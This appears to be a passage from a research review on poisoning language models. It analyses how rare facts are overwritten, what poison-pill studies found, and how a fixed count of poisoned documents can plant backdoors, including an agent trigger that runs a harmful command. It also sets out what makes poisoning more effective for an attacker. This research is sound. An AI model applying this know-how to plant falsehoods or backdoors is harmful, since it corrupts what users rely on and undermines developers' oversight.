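A small model can fail to learn a fact even if the fact appears very often in its training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models of different sizes on it. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of its training data, but recalled 80% of the details when they made up 40%. A model with 70 million weights still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens. That is about once every 170 million tokens, far more often than a larger model would need according to the thresholds in the table.

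Gu and colleagues explain this as a matter of limited capacity. Training favours whatever reduces prediction error most, so a model of size M should store a fact only if that is a better use of its capacity than learning more about the rest of the web. Storing one bit of a fact that makes up a share f of the data reduces the average error by about f. The error on other text falls with model size roughly as A/M^α, so one more bit spent there saves about αA/M^(α+1). The fact becomes worth storing when f exceeds

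f_threshold ≈ αA / M^(α+1)

Below this frequency, a generic guess is good enough. Badhe and colleagues give the example of predicting that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant, which is usually right even if wrong about a particular person.

In a test with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency, the minimum frequency needed to learn a fact fell in proportion to model size raised to the power 1.15. The predicted exponent was 1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of relationship in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, but for these they had to estimate frequency from Wikipedia page views, which track document counts poorly for rare entities.

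The biographies made up a large part of the training data in these experiments, whereas poison would be a tiny part of a web corpus. Real facts also vary in difficulty, which would blur any sudden transition. The threshold for a single fact is the part of the result most likely to carry over. Discarding half of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 37% because the rest then appeared twice as often, which took them above this threshold.

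Differences between models show up mainly on rare facts. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on the same Wikipedia text and counted the sentences that named both halves of each fact. For facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, accuracy was between 79% and 89%, and larger models were not consistently better. For rarer facts it was between 26% and 33%, and in all four designs the larger version did better. To summarise the results, they fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after x sentences:

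P(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α measures how efficiently a model learns, and ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. For a fact that appears in 20 sentences, the curve predicts a 32% chance of a correct answer in the least efficient model and 39% in the most efficient. With no sentences, the chance is 12%, because the models could guess on the multiple-choice test. The curve underestimates accuracy on common facts. It predicts 83% for the most efficient model even after a million sentences, but that model averaged 85% on all facts with 1,024 or more.

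Technical choices in training can also affect how well a model learns rare facts more than they affect its overall scores. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that pre-training with four-bit numbers, which saves computing power, slows the learning of rare facts. The largest model in that study had fewer than 100 million weights.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model may also recognise a fact in one form but not in an equivalent one. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* gives the example of the footballer Diego Maradona and his much less famous brother Raul. An OLMo 2 model with 13 billion weights agreed that Diego had a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul had a sibling named Diego.

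The researchers tested models on facts about siblings, married couples, twinned towns and neighbouring places, and counted how often each name appeared in the training corpus. The models recognised more facts when the sentence began with the common name and ended with the rare one. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference. The test was lenient because a fact counted as recognised if the model agreed with any one of up to 36 wordings. A general tendency to agree with statements about famous people could therefore explain part of the effect of name order.

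A model could also learn a false fact in only one direction. If poisoned documents linked a famous drug to an obscure one, a model might repeat the falsehood when asked about the famous drug but not when asked about the obscure one. A direct probe in only one direction could miss the falsehood.

### A few false documents among trillions of tokens

The thresholds in the table give a rough idea of what happens to the rare drug interaction. If its 20 supporting documents were spread evenly through a corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens, they would be 370 billion tokens apart. That is longer than any of the three thresholds, so the model would forget the truth before it reached the next document. The 50 poisoned documents would be 148 billion tokens apart. By the middle threshold, the model would also forget the false version completely between documents. By the other two, only about 5% or 6% of the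 gain from one document would remain when the next arrived, so all 50 would teach the model little more than one would.

Even a lasting gain might not change the answers users see. Chang and colleagues measured probabilities, not generated text. Badhe and colleagues note that the usual ways of generating text discard unlikely words, which can keep a model from stating a rare fact it has partly learned. The same would apply to a partly learned falsehood.

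This calculation probably overstates how hard both versions are to learn, because models do pick up some facts from very few documents. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with a billion weights at regular intervals during pre-training. The model newly learned 8% of the facts that had appeared one to ten times since the previous test, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy on PopQA questions rose after a single inserted copy. Some of these gains may come from related documents, which the spacing estimate leaves out.

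The poisoned documents also do not arrive at even intervals. If the corpus is in random order, about 44% of the gaps between the 50 documents would be shorter than 87 billion tokens, and about a dozen documents would fall in the last quarter of training, where the model has less time to forget them. Timing also matters in continued pre-training. *When to Review* (2026) reports that reviewing old material at planned intervals gave 49.0% accuracy on old Wikipedia knowledge, against 27.4% when the review concentrated on whatever was currently hardest for the model. Developers can plan such a schedule, but someone who publishes false pages on the web cannot control when the model trains on them.

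Rarity therefore makes the false version harder to learn as well as the true one, and a handful of poisoned documents may have no lasting effect. The invented facts in these experiments had no true version to compete with, so the experiments most closely resemble a data void. Any protection that forgetting provides is likely to weaken as models grow. If the relationship that Gu and colleagues measured holds at larger sizes, a model with 70 billion weights could learn facts, true or false, that are about 14 times rarer than those a model with 7 billion could learn.

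## Why rare facts are easier to overwrite

In practice, a false fact often has to displace a true one that the model has already learned, which experiments with invented facts don't test. A fact the model learned from 20 documents might be easier to displace than one it learned from 20,000. In the most direct test of this idea, the poison-pill study, Peng and colleagues found that false training examples did more damage to obscure topics than to popular ones. All their evidence comes from fine-tuning, and the reason for the difference is much less certain than the difference itself.

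### One false detail in a true text

Peng and colleagues use the term "poison pill" for an otherwise accurate text with one date, place or name changed. In their example, a text about Nvidia gives its founding year as 1990 instead of 1993, places its headquarters in Sacramento instead of Santa Clara, or lists Lisa Su as a co-founder instead of Jensen Huang. They make the same change in every text about the topic. They then produce polished, shortened and expanded versions of each text and convert them into questions and answers, such as the question of when Nvidia was founded, answered with the false date.

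The researchers did this for ten pairs of topics, each with one popular and one obscure member from the same field. They trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged. For each weight matrix W, it trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, and the model then uses

W′ = W + BA

The thickness of A and B, called the rank, was 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, A and B together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix. "Overwriting" is a loose word for what happened in this study, because the old fact remained in W and the model learned a correction on top of it. Removing BA would restore the original model.

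After training, the researchers repeatedly asked about the altered detail and calculated the increase in error,

ΔE = (wrong answers / all answers) − E_base

where E_base is the share of wrong answers before the attack.

### Larger losses on obscure topics

Across the ten fields, 200 poisoned samples raised the error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model by an average of 34.9 percentage points on popular topics and 53.6 points on obscure ones, a statistically significant difference. Peng and colleagues also estimate that the same damage takes about 40% fewer poisoned samples on an obscure topic than on a popular one.

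The preprint that Peng and colleagues posted in February 2025 and the version published that December have the same main results. Both abstracts put the disadvantage of obscure topics at 54.6%. This is probably a slip, because the increase for obscure topics, 53.6, is 53.6% larger than 34.9. (The repeated number is a coincidence.) The published version adds a replication on another model, GLM-4-9B, and an experiment in which 200 people tried to tell true details from altered ones. They were right only 44% of the time, and did better on popular topics than on obscure ones.

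In other runs, the researchers mixed the poisoned samples with 49 or 99 times as much clean text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Obscure topics still suffered more, and Peng and colleagues describe the findings as robust, but the damage was much smaller. With 99 parts of clean text, the plotted increases stay below about 20 points for popular topics and 35 for obscure ones. The clean text was general reading material, so few of its passages would have stated the facts under attack. These runs therefore show the effect of a lower poison rate, but they show little about what happens when true and false statements of the same fact compete. Even the lower rate, about 1%, is far higher than a few web pages could reach in a pre-training corpus.

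The researchers made several further comparisons at 200 samples. The table gives the relative difference in ΔE for each, so 37.2% in the first row means that error rose 1.372 times as much in smaller models as in larger ones.

| Comparison | Popular topics | Obscure topics |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, compared with larger ones | 37.2% more damage | 63.6% more damage |
| Compressed models, compared with the originals | 17.6% more damage | 25.5% more damage |
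| Poison pills, compared with random errors in many places | 32.8% more damage | 65.4% more damage |
| Poison pills, compared with the same false detail plus random errors around it | 25.4% more damage | 53.3% more damage |

The last two rows come from runs with 99 parts of clean text.

### Why matching errors add up

Peng and colleagues explain the advantage of poison pills over random errors by treating a layer of the model as a linear memory. This is the simplified layer described earlier, with weights W, a key k and a value v. Its update formula comes from reducing the squared error ½‖v − Wk‖². The gradient of this error with respect to W is −(v − Wk)kᵀ, so a step of size γ in the opposite direction gives

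ΔW = γ (v − Wk) kᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k gives the change in what the layer returns for that key:

ΔW k = γ ‖k‖² (v − Wk)

Each example therefore closes a fixed fraction, γ‖k‖², of the gap between the current output and v. If every poisoned example pairs k with the same false value, all the steps point the same way, and the gap after n examples is (1 − γ‖k‖²)ⁿ times the original. For instance, if each example closed 1% of the gap, about 13% would remain after 200 examples.

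Random errors pair the key with many different values. Peng and colleagues argue that the resulting steps point in unrelated directions and average out to roughly zero. This is only partly right. For errors that share a key, the average step is

γ ‖k‖² (v̄ − Wk)

where v̄ is the average of the wrong values. It is zero only if v̄ happens to equal what the layer already returns. Otherwise the output drifts away from the true value toward an average that corresponds to no particular answer. Random errors cancel one another, so they do not teach the model any one falsehood, but they can still weaken the truth.

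The results fit this reading better than they fit complete cancellation. If the random errors had cancelled out completely, they would have done almost no damage. According to the third row of the table, they did about 75% as much damage as poison pills on popular topics and about 60% as much on obscure ones.

The derivation is also a simplification. It describes ordinary training of a single linear layer, whereas in the experiments W stayed fixed and training changed A and B in many layers at once. It explains why consistency helps an attacker, but not why rare facts are easier to overwrite. There are three candidate explanations for that.

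### A weaker starting memory

The simplest explanation is that the model learned the rare fact less firmly. Fewer documents support it, so pre-training moved the model toward the true value fewer times, and the false version has less to outweigh.

The linear memory gives a sense of how large this effect might be. Treat the true and false values as unrelated directions, and again let each poisoned example close 1% of the gap. If the layer initially returns the true value at full strength, the false value becomes stronger than the true one after 69 examples. If it starts at half strength, this takes 41 examples, about 40% fewer. The half strength is an invented number, so the match with the measured 40% has no significance, but the calculation does show that a weak start alone could produce a difference of this size.

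Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did not count supporting documents or measure how confident the models were in the true answers before the attack. They argue that scarcity of data cannot be the only cause because compressed models, which inherit their knowledge from the same data, are more fragile. But compression could itself weaken a memory, so this argument does not rule out the explanation.

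### Fewer copies

Peng and colleagues themselves propose two other causes, which could both contribute. One is redundancy. A popular fact appears in many contexts in the training data, so a model may store it in several places, while it may store an obscure fact in only one. If poisoning alters some copies of the popular fact, the others can still produce the right answer.

The researchers tested this indirectly, through model size and compression. A model with more weights has more room for spare copies, and the larger models did resist better in comparisons between Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights and between Qwen2 models with 7 and 72 billion. Compression removes weights. Developers prune a model by cutting out parts of it, and distil one by training a smaller model to imitate it. Minitron-8B, compressed from a model with 15 billion weights, needed roughly 30% fewer poisoned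 samples than the original for the same damage on obscure topics. In the published version, the researchers also cut layers 50 to 58 from the 72-billion-weight Qwen2, and the shorter model was again more vulnerable.

Redundancy could explain these results, but so could a weaker starting memory. Larger models learn rare facts better, so they know them more firmly before the attack, and this advantage should be greatest on obscure topics, as it was. The training method may also have favoured the larger models. All the models used rank 32, and doubling a matrix's rows and columns halves the size of A and B relative to the matrix. None of the experiments located or counted the copies of a fact, so redundancy remains an inference.

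Results from other poisoning studies are mixed on whether larger models are more resistant. Bowen et al. (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. In *PoisonBench* (2024), larger models were more vulnerable to backdoors in the Qwen2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. The AI company Anthropic reports that the same 250 documents in pre-training data planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. These findings do not contradict Peng and colleagues, because they concern behaviours, for which a model may have no earlier memory to overwrite. They do mean that size is not a reliable general defence against poisoning.

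### Fewer related facts

The other proposed cause is that rare facts have fewer associations. Training text links Nvidia to graphics chips, video games, artificial intelligence and rival companies. Peng and colleagues suggest that these links help the model retrieve a fact about Nvidia even when poisoning has damaged part of the memory. Lattice Semiconductor has fewer such links.

The published paper gives some evidence that the links exist. The researchers compared attention patterns in the last layer of a Llama model for a popular topic, an obscure topic and a popular neighbour of both. In eight of the ten fields, the popular topic's pattern was more similar to the neighbour's than the obscure topic's was, and on average its similarity score was 22.8% higher.

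The linear memory shows what such an overlap would do. If training pairs a neighbour's key a with a false value v, the output for another key d changes by

γ (a · d) (v − Wa)

The dot product a · d measures how much the two keys overlap. If they don't overlap, changing the first topic leaves the second unaffected, and the more they overlap, the more the second changes too.

Two experiments fit this formula. In the first, when the researchers poisoned facts about Nvidia until the error on them had risen by about 42 points, the error on its rival AMD rose by about 15, roughly four times as much as on unrelated topics. After attacks on obscure topics, the error on neighbours rose by less than 7.5 points, although the error on the targets rose by about 65. In the second experiment, attacking a popular topic together with a popular neighbour did 26.1% more damage than attacking it alone, while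 obscure topics showed no such effect.

These experiments support the claim that popular topics have stronger links, but they do not show that the links protect a fact. In both experiments, damage spread through the links from one topic to another. The joint attack could mean that the neighbour's true facts had supported the target until they were poisoned too. It could equally mean that poison aimed at the neighbour also damaged the target. Comparing facts that are equally frequent in the corpus but have different numbers of links could separate these explanations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have identified only necessary conditions for redundancy and association to be the cause.

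Research on editing weights gives a little support to the idea that facts connected to many others are harder to overwrite. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) arranges facts in hierarchies and tests an editing method called MEND at each level. With one training example, MEND succeeded on 42.1% of biology facts at the edge of the hierarchy, which have fewer facts depending on them, and 35.2% of those at the root. However, intermediate facts were usually harder to change than root facts, so resistance did not simply increase toward the root. MEND also calculates an edit to the weights, which is a different process from learning from false text.

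### Popular facts can be fragile too

Zhang and colleagues found that when they taught four models false versions of selected facts, such as Lyon as the capital of France, other facts were more likely to turn from right to wrong if they were popular. This was true in all four models and is almost the opposite of what association predicts. The facts came from a network of 432,562 Wikipedia facts, in which two facts are connected if they share an entity. Zhang and colleagues taught the false versions with LoRA, then checked facts up to five connections away, counting only those the model had answered correctly beforehand.

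This result concerns side effects. Zhang and colleagues also write that popular facts are easier to change directly, but their reported flip rates are for facts near the one they changed. The result is consistent with the spread of damage from Nvidia to AMD. A well-connected fact may resist a direct attack but still be vulnerable to errors about its neighbours.

The study also measures a fact's popularity by how many facts in the network share its answer, rather than by how many documents support it. The birthplace of a little-known poet would count as popular if the answer were London, even if only two documents in the corpus stated it. Some of the study's popular facts may therefore be long-tail knowledge, so its results cannot settle whether long-tail facts are easier to overwrite.

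### How far the result reaches

The 200 fine-tuning samples arrived in a short burst and in the same question-and-answer form as the test. In pre-training, a few poisoned documents would be scattered among trillions of tokens, and training on other text could erase the effect of one before the next arrived. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how many web pages an attacker would need.

However, hardly any true statements of the fact appeared during the attack, so only the model's existing memory protected the popular topics. In pre-training, supporting documents appear throughout. A linear memory trained repeatedly on both versions converges to an average weighted by how often each appears. In the invented drug example, the 50 poisoned documents would contribute 71% of that average for the rare interaction, which has 20 supporting documents, and 0.25% for the common one, which has 20,000.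 Pre-training could thus widen the gap between rare and common facts, although this calculation ignores forgetting.

The topics were chosen by page views and search volume, which only roughly track document counts, so the cause is harder to identify. The study also compares only two groups, so it cannot show how vulnerability changes as the number of documents supporting a fact falls from 20,000 to 2,000, 200 or 20. The obscure topics may not be very rare by the standards of a training corpus, since each had enough public text to use as source material for the poisoned documents.

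A more serious problem is that ΔE counts any wrong answer as a success. If the poisoned documents give 1990 as a founding year and the model answers 1987, the error rises as much as if it had answered 1990. The experiment therefore measures how often poisoning makes a model stop giving the correct answer, not how often the model gives the injected one. This probably matters more for obscure topics, where the model could replace a weakly learned fact with a guess. The results still support the conclusion that obscure facts are easier to dislodge, but they do not show that an attacker can more easily install a chosen falsehood.

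Results from weight editing suggest that a fact can be hard to learn without being easy to overwrite. Yi and colleagues edited models to give the correct answers to medical questions, and the models still did worse on rare facts than on common ones. Rare facts were harder to write in as well as harder to learn. One reason they give is that 90.4% of the rare facts had several correct answers, such as a disease with more than one treatment. Scoring that accepts only one answer can then mark a correct one as wrong. This problem is smaller for a founding date, which has a single correct value.

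A high starting error has the opposite effect, because it limits how much further the error can rise. A model that answers 30% of questions wrongly can worsen by at most 70 points, while one that starts at 5% can worsen by 95. Peng and colleagues do not report the starting errors. If the model started at 5% for popular topics and 30% for obscure ones, the attack would have eliminated 37% of its correct answers about popular topics and 77% of those about obscure ones. The true gap in vulnerability could therefore be larger than the reported 18.7 points.

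Error on the obscure topics rose by 53.6 points, so the model must have answered at least 53.6% of those questions correctly before the attack, which means it had already learned most of these facts. Models never learn many of the facts that appear in only a handful of documents, and an attack can't overwrite what a model never learned. The result applies best to facts that are rare enough for the model's memory of them to be weak but common enough for it to have learned them.

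The study also has no matched control, so additional training of any kind might have caused some of the damage. The Nvidia experiment allows a rough estimate of this general damage: if the error on AMD rose by 15 points, about four times the rise on unrelated topics, general damage was around 4 points. That is too small to explain an increase of 53.6 points, unless general damage is far greater for obscure topics than it was for the unrelated topics in that experiment.

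### When both versions appear in training

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) come closer to testing direct competition in *Layer of Truth*. They took 52 facts, most of them well known, and wrote a plausible false version of each, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They expressed both versions in many styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. They then continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, on only these texts, and varied the share that was false.

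Unlike Peng and colleagues, they counted the injected answer separately from other wrong or unclear answers:

| Share of the texts that were false | Answers that matched the injected one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. This is good evidence that continued pre-training can replace an established fact with a chosen falsehood, provided that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. When the two were equally common, the false answer appeared less than a third of the time.

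The abstract of *Layer of Truth* says that over 55% of responses flipped when at least 50% of the texts were false, but the results show this only for 90% and 100%. An earlier version of the abstract stated that flips occur "with minimal poisoned exposure". The later figures do not support this if exposure means the share of false texts, since few answers changed at 10%. The claim is more defensible if exposure means the amount of training, because when all the texts were false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps, or at most about a million tokens. These shifts also tended to come suddenly, after long stretches without change.

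Churina and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that, in the one with 3 billion weights, the change was concentrated in the last dozen or so of its 36 layers. Copying the internal state of an unpoisoned model into a single layer of the poisoned one restored the correct preference for up to 56.8% of the poisoned answers. Because that state came from the unpoisoned model, the experiment shows where the two models differ but does not prove that the poisoned model still contained the correct answers.

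One finding goes against the claim that rare facts are easier to overwrite, because concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones. The comparison is weak, since it covered only 52 facts and the researchers did not count how often each appeared in the original training data. Some false answers may also have been more believable than others. For example, "ball" is a very easy substitute for "puck". Still, if rarity were the main influence on vulnerability, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

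### Consistent falsehoods

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems to test whether training favours the truth when true and false versions are equally common. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others they all followed the same false rule.

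Earlier tests of this kind usually asked whether a model gave the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. This favours the truth unfairly when errors vary. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among ten wrong ones. The correct answer beats each wrong one by ten to one, although the model is no more likely to be right than wrong. Krestnikov instead added up all the possible errors:

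share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models with 3.5 to 86 million weights scored 43.5% to 48.8%. Most of the shortfall arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text gets a higher probability. With solutions of equal length, the scores were 46.7% to 49.3%. In models with up to 3.08 billion weights, the scores stayed within about a point of 50%, so training had not filtered out the false rule.

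The model's preference for the false rule rose quickly once that rule was more common than the truth. It preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception to the main result. The largest of the original models preferred the correct solution over that rule's answer in 55.6% of comparisons, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. An earlier version of the paper claimed that models prefer whichever set of answers is easier to compress, but Krestnikov withdrew the evidence for that after better controls removed the effect.

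The comparison with factual poisoning is loose, because a rule of arithmetic applies to many problems, while a false drug interaction is a single fact. In a second experiment, which is somewhat closer to factual poisoning, Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", and mixed the altered text with an equal amount of accurate text. The models preferred the true paragraph to the false one in only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, so they did not filter out these errors either.

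If the same holds for rare facts, an attacker gains by making all the poisoned documents agree. Honest mistakes by different web authors tend to vary, so the true version may keep an advantage over each of them, but it would not have that advantage over fifty documents that give the same false answer. This is an inference from small models, most of which learned only mathematics.

### One error among true statements

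The poison pill may also be more effective because the text around the error is true. Errors in ordinary writing may cluster, because some authors and websites are less reliable than others. A model could then predict text more accurately by learning to recognise unreliable text and expecting more falsehoods in it.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) looked for clustering of false events within 2,913 news articles. Annotators had labelled about 2.1% of the events "certainly false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have the label 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high. This is only indirect evidence about misinformation, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A correct report that a meeting did not take place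 therefore also counts as "false".

The researchers then trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false. The models first memorised the facts. Much later, they developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones, and became less confident in the memorised answer when the preceding statement was false. Llama 3, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, reacted similarly. After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of the next sentence a probability 4.55 times lower than after true ones.

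This suggests why a single error might be hard for a model to discount. When a page is full of falsehoods, the model could learn to treat the next claim as unreliable, or as something found only in text of that kind. One wrong date on an otherwise accurate page provides no such signal. This is an inference, since Ravfogel and colleagues did not study poisoning. It fits the last row of the first table, where the same false detail did less damage when Peng and colleagues surrounded it with other errors. But those errors may simply have interfered with learning. Peng and colleagues also turned their texts into questions and answers, so the models may often have seen the false detail without the true sentences that originally surrounded it.

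## How many poisoned documents are needed

Even if all the poisoned documents agree, an attacker has to get enough of them into the corpus. Researchers used to measure this as a poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly used 0.1%. In a corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens, like that of the OLMo models, 0.1% is 7.4 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share, a few hundred might be enough, and that number would not grow with the corpus.

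The experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues could not show whether poisoning depends on the rate of poisoned documents or on their count. Their models all trained on the same amount of text, so a given rate always meant the same count. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of text and kept the count fixed.

### 250 documents at every size

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard estimate of the most efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

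The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger string. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 is equivalent to choosing each token from 50 equally likely options. The text was visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

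The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The outcome hardly changed even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in every model, once the model had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden any weakening of the poison by the extra clean text. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text test for this by varying the corpus fourfold at a fixed model size, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the result. Fourfold is a narrow range, though, and Wei and colleagues found that a corpus five times larger weakened the memorisation of inserted passages. The difference may arise because memorisation can weaken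 gradually, while collapse into gibberish is all-or-nothing.

The researchers tried three numbers of poisoned documents, and 250 was the smallest that worked. The true minimum for this attack lies somewhere between 100, which was too few, and 250.

Applying this result to current corpora requires a large extrapolation. The largest run used 260 billion tokens, with poisoned documents about a billion tokens apart. In a corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 30 billion tokens apart. Based on Chang and colleagues' estimates of forgetting, a model would keep about half of what it gained from one document by the time it reached the next at the shorter spacing, but only between a tenth and a fifth at the longer spacing. Those estimates come from invented facts, and triggers may behave differently. The number of documents needed stayed constant up to 260 billion tokens, but it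 could start to rise somewhere above that.

### Other backdoors

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pre-training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point, at poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. In another test, copies of the model saved about 25%, 50% and 99% of the way through training all learned the switch after four fully poisoned batches, however much clean text they had already been trained on. Later training on clean text weakened the backdoor roughly in line with the logarithm of time, the same pattern Chang and colleagues found when models forget facts.

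The count also mattered more than the rate in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, switched languages at least 80% of the time after between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. To summarise these runs, the researchers fitted the formula

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. It is a rough summary, since it predicts 80% success after 32 to 37 examples, fewer than the experiments needed. The number also depended on the training settings. With 1,000 examples in total, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights, to a sixteenth.

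More complicated behaviours may take far more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues say they studied only a narrow subset of backdoors, and they leave open whether complicated ones need more. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that their largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial models, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex policy in one of the leading models.

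Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder case, in which a trigger causes an agent that operates a computer to run a harmful command. They measured success after all the later training that turns a base model into such an agent, and counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. With 250 poisoned documents, no prompt succeeded in models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion weights. With 50,000, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, respectively.

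Neither the count nor the rate of poisoned documents explains these three results, since the count was the same each time and the rate was highest for the smallest model, which had the lowest success. But each result comes from a single run, so chance could account for the pattern. In a separate test at a rate of 0.1%, three runs of the largest model that differed only in their random starting point ended between 3.8% and 20.0%. The models that scored zero at 250 documents may never have learned the behaviour, or may have lost it in later training.

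### Why a trigger is a special case

A made-up trigger is the extreme case of a rare fact, since no clean documents support it. The linear memory from the previous section shows why corpus size could be irrelevant for such a trigger. Its key overlaps with almost nothing in ordinary text, so clean documents barely change its output, whether there are a million or a billion of them. If each poisoned document closes a fraction c of the gap between the current output and the false one, the remaining gap depends only on c and the number of poisoned documents.

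Supporting documents change this because they share the fact's key. Each of them pulls the output back toward the true answer. Suppose the memory starts empty and reads F false and T true documents in random order. The average strength of the false answer at the end is then

F / (F + T) × [1 − (1 − c)^(F + T)]

and the strength of the true answer is the same with T in place of the F on top. The first factor is the false share of the documents about this fact, and the second is how much the layer has learned about the fact from either side. When T is zero, the first factor is 1 and only the count matters. When there are thousands of documents on the fact, the second factor is practically 1 and only the share matters.

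This model of memory is too simple to give usable numbers, and it leaves out forgetting. It still suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant for triggers and other things that clean text does not mention, but should vary for well-documented facts.

### From rates to counts

Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoning could instil something closer to a belief, a preference for one brand over another. They pre-trained five models on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. Each run drew on 40 of these texts. They then used 20 other questions to measure how often a model gave the answer favouring the intended brand a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

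The researchers report poison rates but not counts. They state that each model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the rates can be converted to token counts. A model with 65 million weights was trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, so a poison rate of 0.01% is about 260,000 tokens. The table gives this count for each base model, followed by the change in its preference in percentage points.

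| Model size | At 0.001% | At 0.01% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 tokens: +3.0 | 260,000 tokens: +9.5 | 2.6 million tokens: +18.6 |
| 150 million | 60,000 tokens: +4.7 | 600,000 tokens: +16.0 | 6 million tokens: +20.1 |
| 260 million | 104,000 tokens: +6.5 | 1.0 million tokens: +15.1 | 10.4 million tokens: +19.6 |
| 709 million | 284,000 tokens: +11.1 | 2.8 million tokens: +17.6 | 28.4 million tokens: +20.7 |
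| 1.3 billion | 520,000 tokens: +11.2 | 5.2 million tokens: +18.7 | 52 million tokens: +19.0 |

Graf and colleagues do not make the comparisons below, which rest on this conversion. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the shift in preference is nearly four times as large in the largest model as in the smallest, so the rate alone does not determine the effect. The number of poison tokens predicts the shift better. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% differ tenfold in poison rate, but both were trained on 260,000 to 285,000 poison tokens, and their preferences moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points. Their shifts are also similar at ten times those rates, which correspond to 2.6 and 2.8 million poison tokens. One pair fits the pattern poorly, since 600,000 tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the 1.3-billion-parameter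 model by only 11.2. When all 15 results are sorted by token count, the shift rises fairly steadily until about 2.6 million tokens and then levels off near 20 points.

This is weaker evidence for the count than it looks. Every model was trained on 40 tokens per weight, so the amount of clean text grew with the model. A larger corpus may well dilute the poison while the larger model learns more from each example, and the two effects could roughly cancel. Souly and colleagues also changed the corpus while keeping the model size fixed, but this study did not. The test had only 60 questions across the three pairs of brands, so differences of a point or two mean little.

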